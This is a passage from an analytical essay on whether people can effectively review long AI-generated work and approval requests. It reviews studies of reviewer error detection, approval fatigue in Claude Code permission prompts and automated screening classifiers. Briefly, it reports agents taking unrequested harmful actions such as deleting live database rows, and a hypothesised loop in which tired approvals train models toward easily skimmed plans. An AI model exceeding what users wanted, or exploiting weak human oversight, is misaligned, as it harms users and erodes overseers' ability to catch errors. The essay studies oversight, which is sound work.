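*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when there is more work than people can check. It covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it.

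The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
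| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This directly supports treating attention as limited, since people responded to the extra work mostly by approving more. But a reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, so the figures don't measure how closely anyone looked.

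Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and an AI-authored change was no more likely to precede a bug fix than a new feature by the same author. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The county would have even less evidence of quality. A software company can undo a bad change within days, while a levee that is too low may look fine for decades before a big flood exposes the mistake.

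Other data suggest the pressure extends beyond this company. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported more pull requests needing review since AI-authored ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people usually reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors account for it.

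Supporters of fewer checks want people to choose what they leave unchecked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how an organisation could instead drift into leaving work unchecked. As automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets more expensive, companies have a growing incentive to use work that nobody has verified. The paper recommends deciding in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer, setting targets for how thoroughly people review the others, and keeping track of the code they no longer read.

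### What oversight costs

Pan supports his argument with a cost estimate from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. For a banking customer-service agent, McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of variable running costs, and tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) 20 to 25%. On those figures, halving oversight would cut variable costs by at least 35%, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by about 10 to 12%.

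McKinsey attributes its estimates to its own analysis and work with clients, but does not explain how it calculated this one. The percentages leave out fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance, and McKinsey says tokens account for a larger share of the cost in tasks such as generating code. Even if oversight is the most expensive part of the service, it could be worth paying for, depending on what the reviewers catch.

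The argument is also stronger for a bank that repeats the same task thousands of times than for a county that makes one plan. Two weeks of the engineer's salary would be less than 0.1 per cent of the $40 million budget. She has better reasons to ration her checks, such as the board's deadline and the limits of her concentration.

### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic objection to leaving people with only the supervision. She was a psychologist studying industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automated whatever they could, then expected the operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed. Bainbridge identified several problems with that arrangement:

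- Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for months may no longer be experienced when the alarm sounds.
- Knowledge of a process develops through practice and feedback. The first generation of monitors was relying on skills from earlier manual work, which their successors would not have.
- An operator builds up a picture of the current situation gradually. Someone who takes over suddenly has to decide with very little information.
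- If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person has no sure way to tell which of its decisions to accept.

She called this last job "an impossible task". She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give operators so little practice.

Some of this applies to the flood plan. An engineer who has not calculated a peak flow for ten years may not notice that one looks low. But she has days to respond, while an operator in a failing plant may have only seconds, so she can reopen the gauge records or call a hydrologist.

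Recent work on AI agents raises similar concerns. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said "my coding skills are getting rusty" after generating everything with AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee more work than they can follow may eventually lose the knowledge they need to oversee it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver must judge each decision as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions. It also argues that current interfaces do little to help.

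These objections apply to frequent approvals as well as rare ones. Clicking "approve" five times gives the engineer no practice in hydrology. Bainbridge describes operators whose managers make them keep a log so that they stay alert, and observes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Her remedies have operators do the work themselves, either through a short period of manual control in each shift or through regular practice on a simulator. The county engineer could calculate one important figure herself in every project, and checking less elsewhere might give her the time.

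Supporters can also reply that directing an agent still takes expertise. Anthropic's June study rated users from novice to expert at the task. It counted a session as a verified success if the user appeared to get what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as a passing test. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for intermediate users and above. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 15% for experts and 4% for novices.

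This answers part of Bainbridge's objection, because it suggests that people who know the subject can use their knowledge while the agent does most of the work. It does not show that they will keep that knowledge, or that newcomers will acquire it. The study covers seven months, and many of the experts may have learned their subject before they had agents. A model also judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude, so the method may account for some of the link between the two.

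### Long tasks that still needed steering

A more direct objection comes from a company that wants to automate much of its research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of its researchers' successful 4-to-8-hour agent tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need. Leaving the agents alone until they finished would have been risky, because some of those tasks might have failed without the intervention.

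Somewhat under half of the successful tasks involved no human intervention. The rest did, but it is unclear how many of them would have failed without it. The count doesn't distinguish one small clarification from a series of rescues, or show whether the agent would have recovered by itself. An automated classifier determined which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

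Supporters of pausing or interrupting can easily accept the figure because it describes people stepping in during the work without approving every step. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output. But that is a share of text, and a decision that redirects a whole project may take only one sentence.

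The figure is harder to reconcile with automated screening followed by human review of the result. A researcher who intervenes halfway through a task can redirect the remaining hours of work, but a review of the finished result comes too late for that.

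## Whether people catch errors in long AI-generated analyses

Arguments for checking AI work, whether at five points or one, depend on the reader noticing much of what is wrong with it. The evidence that readers do this is weaker than either side needs. Most studies of AI output don't measure the share of errors people catch, but record other results, such as whether people reached the right answer or how many mistakes a second reader found later. The clearest detection rates come from medical journals and predate language models.

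### What expert readers miss in journal articles

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal had accepted. They sent the altered paper to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. The average reviewer mentioned about two of the eight weaknesses. Ten percent found four or more, and 16% found none.

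Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 reviewers for the same journal three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers attended a workshop or used a self-study package between papers, but the training made little difference.

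A second reader would probably find many of the same errors as the first. Of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper, more than 60% spotted its biased method of assigning patients to treatments. That is far above the average for a planted error, so other errors must have been hard for nearly everyone to spot.

These rates may understate how many errors reviewers noticed. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the other seven. The county engineer might likewise send the plan back after reporting only the outdated peak flow, and the corrected version would still contain the other errors.

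The journal reviewers had an easier job in other ways. They were specialists who expected to criticise, and the papers were much shorter than a 40-page plan. The planted errors were mostly flaws in method that a careful reader could find in the manuscript, whereas the engineer couldn't find the wrong peak flow from the plan alone.

### Looking things up without finding the mistake

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether outside research helps people catch errors of that kind. Each of 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read a long answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools, and gave a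 final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

After doing their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, which research should have made them less sure of. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so they had learned something, but too little to reverse the effect of having read the answer. On average they got 74% of the questions right. A second group, which also received the model's suggestions about what to research, got 73%. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4, without doing the 16 hours of research, would have got 75%.

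One participant who accepted a wrong answer explained that there was no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already believes. However, finding no contradiction is a good reason for more confidence if the search would probably have turned up any that existed. A layperson with 20 minutes to research a surgical question is unlikely to find one. The model's suggestions didn't help much either, as experts who examined them for the 12 questions it had got wrong thought only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

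The county engineer could make the same mistake with the peak flow if she finds the figure in three other reports and takes that as confirmation, when all three copied it from the same old study. Unlike the freelancers, though, she knows the subject and could go straight to the gauge records. The experiment tested non-experts on two-choice questions, and its authors warn that the bias may be weaker when experts do the judging or the answers are easier to evaluate.

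Questioning the model was no better as a way to check it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, before answering. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

A study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had seemed to show the opposite, because people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that on factual questions, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right, and those who exchanged none did best. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the pattern is also consistent with people answering when they knew the answer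 and otherwise accepting what the model told them. That strategy raises the score without catching any errors in subjects the person doesn't know, which is where a facilitator most needs help.

### Accepting flaws in one's own field

Professional training might make people more critical of AI output. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they turned written news stories into short videos. A tool built on GPT-4 suggested characters and drafted scripts. The students edited the drafts, often changing about half the text, then acted them out on camera. A faculty member acting as editor reviewed every video.

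In the first versions of 26 videos, the editor found 15 major errors, each serious enough that the student had to refilm the whole video. She attributed 11 of these, and 15 of the 19 minor errors, to the AI. The students had spoken the lines aloud, so they had not simply skimmed the text. When the researchers asked why they had kept phrases such as "a comedy of wonders", a typical reply was "I guess it seemed OK". Two professional television journalists who tried the tool for four weeks also accepted flawed suggestions.

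The editor attributed 11 of the 15 major errors that got through to the AI, but this count doesn't show what share of AI errors the students caught, because it leaves out those they had already removed. The students would have caught 89% of the major AI errors if the drafts had contained 100, but only 8% if the drafts had contained 12. Students also used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos, so most errors would probably have come from AI drafts even if the students had been equally careful with everything. The editor also attributed any error in an AI-drafted script to the AI, even if a student had since edited the script.

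Four of the 11 errors were an overly positive or promotional tone, two were excessive length and two were a lack of facts. None of these would stand out to someone checking each statement for accuracy. The students did notice when the tool made socially inappropriate suggestions, such as having them play pregnant Black women in a story about birth support. They also improved with practice. Every student's first video needed a complete reshoot, while three later videos needed no changes. But an editor told them each week what they had missed, and an engineer who commissions one flood plan doesn't get that kind of feedback.

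Consultants did worse with AI than without it on a task that researchers had designed to mislead the model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. The task was to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The right answer depended on details in the notes, and the spreadsheet alone pointed to a different one. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it after brief training in how to prompt it.

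That result is out of date as evidence about models, since current systems can solve many problems that GPT-4 got wrong. The consultants' behaviour may have changed less. Many submitted the wrong recommendation even though they had the interview notes in front of them. The $12 million for pumps on page 34 poses a similar problem, because the engineer has to notice that one part of the material changes the meaning of another. But the consultants were writing their own answers with the model's help and had no finished document to inspect, so the 19 points measure the harm from relying on the model, not how often people detect errors.

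### Experts who already knew the question

The closest evidence to a full AI-run workflow comes from research papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had not yet published. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use to plan the research, run experiments and write a paper. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

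The reviewers rejected both papers. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They objected to poorly justified choices of data and experiments, and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their main ideas on small datasets, some hand-picked and some artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

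This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to check only the final document. The agents made their worst choices early, when they designed the research, and the reviewers could still see the resulting flaws in the finished papers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have had the same record. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The flaws were not well hidden, since the agents had asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times, and those reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections. Kirgis and colleagues didn't list every error in the papers, so we don't know what share the human reviewers found.

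They chose the original authors because ordinary peer review is erratic. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two separate committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original authors had spent months on the exact question the agent was trying to answer, which few facilitators will have done. If the engineer had already spent months working out how to protect the county, she would need the AI system's plan less.

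### What people say they check

Many people say they check what AI tells them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, using an open question about whether they checked AI results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. Only 25% mentioned comparing the result with another source, although others may have done so without mentioning it.

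Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when the only errors left are hard to spot. The county's outdated peak flow, for example, would not look suspicious. Some respondents had stopped checking because earlier answers seemed reliable, but that impression is a poor guide if they never learned which answers were wrong.

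The survey covers everyday use by the general public, and people may overstate how careful they are. Even an honest report of checking is weak evidence that the check worked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on plausible but false AI answers, distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, verifying it successfully, and relying on it. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification. A researcher who sees people reject a wrong answer often can't tell whether they found the error or just distrusted the AI.

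Data analysts work on material more like the county's evidence file. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) observed 22 analysts examining analyses produced by an AI assistant. The analysts had the assistant's explanations and code, and charts and tables of the data. Sometimes they read the explanation or the code to see what the assistant had done. At other times they checked whether the values in the data made sense, and many moved between the two.

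Checking the procedure and checking the data would both help the county engineer, but they catch different errors. She could follow the procedure to see whether the system had used an appropriate method to estimate the once-in-a-century flood. She would have to check the data to learn that the measurements stopped before the housing development was built. Gu and colleagues studied how analysts verify AI-generated analyses, and their study doesn't provide a detection rate that the county could use.

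### What a labelled error looks like

To measure whether people catch errors in AI-written reasoning, researchers need texts in which experts have already marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of such texts, one each on medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and a fifth that mixes law, surgery and Lojban. Some of the errors arose naturally when a model answered a hard question. For the mathematics texts, a model inserted an error into a correct solution, and the researchers reviewed and repaired the result. For the science texts, specialists, most with doctorates, rewrote many of the flawed solutions so that the error would fool a non-expert with time to search the internet.

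An example from the programming texts shows how small a decisive error can be. The task is to read the heights of ten mountains and print the three tallest. The program sorts the heights correctly but skips any height equal to the one before it, so if two of the tallest mountains are both 900 metres high, it prints only two numbers. An AI-written argument that the program works describes each step accurately and even includes a remark that the check for equal heights is unnecessary. The error is the claim that this check "does not affect the correctness of the solution". In one of the labels, an expert quotes that sentence and explains which input would make the program fail.

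A reader who checked each step of the argument against the program would find no false description until the end. The error is a wrong judgement about a fact stated in the argument. The critique of the flood plan would contain the same kind of error if it mentioned the four-inch rise downstream but called it minor.

For most of the collections, Recchia and colleagues also recorded whether human experts rejected a flawed text and, separately, whether they identified the error in the label.

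| What the experts examined | Who examined it | Flawed items rejected | Flawed items with the right error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | One programmer | 98% | Not measured |
| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | One programmer | 92% | 60% |
| Single sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 90% | 85% |
| Single sentences about Lojban | One expert speaker | 87% | 87% |
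| Single sentences about US law | One lawyer | 82% | 59% |
| Long answers to medical questions | One clinician | 44% | 34% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a flawed reason | One programmer | Not measured | 26% |

Detection rates vary too widely to give a single figure for human reviewers. The programmers did best on whole programs, where they were instructed to support a rejection with a test case that the program failed. The clinicians, who had no such test, accepted 92% of the correct medical answers but also more than half of the flawed ones. The 44% reflects unusually hard material, since the researchers had picked mostly questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and the two clinicians who first assessed each question chose the same answer only 61% of the time.

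The high rates for single sentences also overstate how well people would catch errors in practice, but for different reasons. The experts had to give a verdict on every sentence, which few readers of a plan would do. The figures also exclude sentences on which the experts who wrote the labels disagreed, between 16% and 20% depending on the subject. A facilitator would probably hesitate over those sentences too. An AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may have misjudged some.

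If a reviewer sends back a flawed text without identifying the error, the revision may not fix it. Suppose the engineer returns the plan because the levee seems too expensive. The system may make the levee cheaper without correcting the peak flow.

The conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests that flaws are harder to find in an argument that reaches the right conclusion by faulty reasoning than in one with a wrong conclusion, which would lower the figure in the bottom row of the table. Two competent programmers may also describe the problem with such an argument differently, which would lower the figure further. If the levee really is the best option, the engineer may read the case for it less critically and miss that the agents dismissed the danger to the town downstream on false grounds.

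### Why length makes errors harder to find

None of these studies put the same errors in both a short text and a long one, so the effect of length alone is unknown. Still, there are good reasons to expect people to catch a smaller share of errors in 40 pages than in two.

#### Missing material

To notice that the plan leaves out home buy-outs, the engineer needs her own idea of which options it should contain, and a long document makes that harder to keep in mind. Six options with five pages of analysis each look thorough, and after reading 30 pages about levees, pumps and reservoirs, she is likely to be comparing those options with one another instead of looking for others. Looking things up doesn't help either, because sources can't contradict an option the plan never mentions, and the freelancers took the absence of contradiction as support. AlgorithmWatch's advice to list stakeholders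 and trade-offs before opening the chatbot is therefore sensible, although nobody has tested how many omissions it catches.

#### Claims that depend on earlier pages

Some errors can be found only by comparing two statements. The $31 million in the summary and the $12 million on page 34 are both accurate, so the engineer won't notice the problem if she checks each figure separately. A memo with 10 claims has 45 pairs that could conflict, and a file with 200 claims has 19,900. The claims in most pairs are unrelated, but she doesn't know in advance which ones are related, and she may have read the first claim in a pair an hour before the second.

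Figures that depend on one another also give readers false reassurance. The system calculates the height of the levee from the peak flow, the cost from the height, and the number of protected homes from the peak flow and the height. If the peak flow is wrong, the other figures are wrong too, but they all still agree, so checking the plan for consistency won't reveal the error. The peak flow also seems better supported as more pages build on it, though they add no new evidence for it.

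#### Fluent prose

A confused paragraph in a colleague's report can be a sign of confused thinking. AI text often lacks that signal. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and false answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. They also report that explanations can make people rely more on an AI answer whether it is right or wrong, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. Long analyses may have the same effect, since they consist largely of explanation.

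Agents don't always write well. Reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues complained of dense prose in which it was hard to tell what mattered, and gave the two papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. Such prose makes errors harder to find, because the reader has to work out what a sentence means before she can judge whether it is true.

#### The cost of opening sources

Blanchard and colleagues found that source citations worked better than general warnings that AI can make mistakes. Citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. But a little time per claim adds up over a long document. If the engineer spent 20 minutes on each of the 200 claims, as the freelancers did on each question, she would need about 67 hours. One person in the survey by Kelley and colleagues didn't check at all because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

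As readers leave more sources unopened, they may start to treat a citation as a substitute for checking the source. A cited figure can still be outdated, as the county's peak flow is.

Shortening an analysis helps readers catch errors when it removes repetition and puts related figures side by side, but hurts when it removes the working they need to find a mistake. If the system had delivered only a one-page recommendation for a $31 million levee, the engineer could not have compared that figure with the table on page 34. The programmers who caught 98% of faulty programs had the complete programs to examine.

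### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies measured how many errors a person finds in a complete multi-phase AI plan, and apparently no other published study has. The journal experiments used human-written papers, the freelancers judged single answers, and the authors who rejected the agents' papers had no planted errors to find. The county therefore can't assume that its engineer would catch 29% or 44% of the major errors, or any other share reported in this research.

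Researchers could use existing methods to test directly whether people catch errors in long AI-generated analyses. An AI system would produce a flood plan in five phases, and a panel of hydrologists, planners and accountants would correct it with no time limit. The researchers would then plant ten errors, two in each phase, including a slanted criterion, an outdated number, a missing option, a false reply to an objection and a total that leaves out a cost. The panel would decide beforehand which errors were consequential.

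The readers should be people who do this kind of work, such as county engineers. The researchers would randomly assign them either to check the output of each phase or to read only the finished plan. Everyone would get the same total time, because otherwise the group with more checkpoints might do better just from having more hours. Some readers in each group would receive a plan without planted errors, to show how often people object to sound work. Readers would have to mark the passage they objected to and explain what was wrong with it, so that a rejection for the wrong reason would not count as a detection.

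If a reader corrects an early error, such as a wrong criterion in the brief, the option list and everything after it should change. The journal experiments didn't have this complication. The researchers could run the system again after each correction, but then every reader would see a different plan, possibly with new errors that nobody had counted. They could instead prepare the alternatives in advance. With five errors that a reader might or might not correct, they would need up to 32 versions of the later material, which is laborious but feasible if an AI system drafts them and the panel checks them.

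The experiment would need more readers than most of the AI studies had, but fewer than the journal studies. Suppose individual detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The researchers would then need about 63 readers in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. At ten hours each, those 126 readers would spend 1,260 hours of professional time, and the readers of the clean plans would add more. Paying for that time would be expensive for a university, though it would be a small fraction of the cost of a $40 million levee.

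Readers who know they are in an experiment may look harder for errors than they would in their ordinary work. Telling them only that the plan might contain errors, without saying how many, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Researchers could also embed the test in real work, provided the organisation agrees and someone is guaranteed to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on the plan.

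If people who checked each phase left fewer consequential errors than people who spent the same hours on the finished plan, the result would provide the missing evidence for checking every phase. If those who read the finished plan did as well or better, perhaps because they could see how the parts fitted together, a county interested only in accuracy could drop the intermediate checkpoints. If both groups missed most of the errors, the county would need another way to protect the levee from a wrong number, and it would have to justify its checkpoints on other grounds, such as having a person who can answer the homeowner's question.

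## What repeated approval requests do to attention

More checkpoints mean more requests for approval, and people may read each request less carefully as the number grows. Developers call this approval fatigue. If the effect is strong, an engineer who reviews a plan at five checkpoints could miss more problems than an engineer who reads the finished plan once, even if both spend the same number of hours. The most direct evidence comes from coding agents, which can ask a developer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

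### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

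Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The classifier, auto mode's screening model, blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers stopped six of the commands it allowed, so 110 got past both. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to catch.

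Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving prompts quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing of the dangerous command at random.

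Even if fatigue explains the whole drop, it explains only a small part of the misses. About five out of six testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, when they had answered few prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default on several of its subscription plans. The testers had little reason to protect an environment that held none of their work, and some may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a study of people searching images for rare objects, suggests that motivation affects how many they miss. Anthropic's article also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused one in seven prompts at random, without reading any, would have matched the testers' score.

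Data from real projects show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But most of these users could choose their mode, and people may keep manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

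The classifier's 89% may also overstate its performance, because the commands were clear cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them.

None of these rates applies directly to the flood plan. A dangerous command can look dangerous on its own, but the outdated peak flow doesn't look wrong, so the engineer's job is harder than the testers'. But she cares whether the levee holds, expects to find problems, and would see five requests instead of 50.

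### Why users approve commands and reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. The experiment supports that interpretation, but the approval rate alone does not, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

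The gap between commands and plans has at least four possible explanations, and each would give the county different advice.

| Why users might reject more plans | Data that would support it | What it would mean for the county |
|---|---|---|
| Plans are rarer, so each one gets more attention | The same users reject fewer plans when researchers show them more | Keep the number of checkpoints small |
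| Plans are easier to judge | Users find more planted errors in plans than in commands when they see equally few of each | Present each phase in terms the engineer can judge |
| Plans are more often wrong | Independent experts find faults in far more plans than commands | Check the phases where the system errs most |
| Users reject plans as a matter of taste | Users reject plans that experts consider sound, and disagree about which ones | Don't treat rejections as errors caught |

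Usage logs could give a first answer about whether users review plans more carefully when they see fewer of them, because some sessions contain many plans and others only one. But difficult projects probably produce more plans and worse ones, so an experiment that set the number of plans would be more convincing. To tell whether users asked for changes because of personal preference or because the plan was wrong, researchers would have to read what users asked Claude to change and have experts judge the plan without knowing whether the user had accepted it.

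Taste and real mismatches probably explain much of the gap. Users of coding agents make most of the planning decisions themselves, and rejecting a plan before work begins is an easy way to ask for a different approach. They are less likely to have a preference about a command, since few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

The county's option list and brief resemble plans more than commands because they are few, written in plain language, and about what the engineer wants. The 97% figure would predict her behaviour better if the system asked her to approve each of its 300 searches. But people who readily reject plans may still miss what is wrong with them.

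### How reliable automation draws attention away

Long before coding agents existed, researchers studied people who supervise machines that usually work. In their review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that people became complacent, monitoring the automation too little, when they had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention.

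One account describes a developer who answers permission prompts in the middle of a project. Each prompt interrupts work that needs thought, and the last 40 were harmless, so glancing at the next one for a second may be a sensible use of time. But the habit fails when a prompt does matter. The same account suggests that the county engineer would monitor the system better if she set aside a morning to review each product than if she approved it between meetings. Approval requests that arrive whenever the system finishes make it more likely that she will approve products between meetings.

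#### Errors that hardly ever appear

Attention can also fail when a person's only task is checking and there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

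The gap was even wider in a phone game about baggage screening. Players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted those very rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of cases.

Specialists doing their ordinary work can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during normal screening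 than in the later session.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss targets more often when they are rare. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or get used to answering "no". In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

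If ten of the 200 claims in the county's evidence file were wrong, errors would be about as rare as the targets in some of these experiments, and with only one wrong claim they would be ten times rarer. The comparison is loose, because the engineer reads and reasons about claims while a screener scans pictures. But if it holds, she will catch a smaller share of the errors as AI systems improve.

People can catch a smaller share of errors and still let fewer through. In 1,000 of the luggage pictures, they would miss about 35 of 500 tools when half the pictures contained one, but only three of 10 when 1% did. A more reliable AI system therefore still leaves fewer mistakes after a human check. However, Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says that motivating people to stay vigilant gets more expensive as AI errors become rarer. It recommends asking people to decide when the AI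 deserves trust rather than to check everything.

#### Good answers that hide later mistakes

Reliance can also build up over repeated use, even when the requests are far apart. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) compared chatbot help that gave instructions for a task, the answer alone, or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), he writes that formats built for immediate efficiency, especially those that give direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system then gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The 2026 article doesn't give the size of the effect.

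A workflow that presents a finished recommendation resembles the answer-only format. The engineer may see no more than five requests in one project, but if the system has produced ten sound plans in a row, she may read the eleventh with little suspicion. Spatola adds that deadlines and productivity targets make this reliance seem reasonable to people working under them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how careless approvals could make the system harder to supervise. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, a tired user who accepts a smooth summary rewards the model for smooth summaries. Later versions may then produce more confident, easily skimmed plans, which people scrutinise even less. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not measure it.

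### Remedies that researchers have tested

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and many sensible ideas for keeping them alert have failed to fix this in experiments. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Recording them on video improved detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Adding a second reader had mixed results. Most of these measures resemble features a software designer might add to an approval screen, such as a countdown before the button works.

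#### Fewer requests

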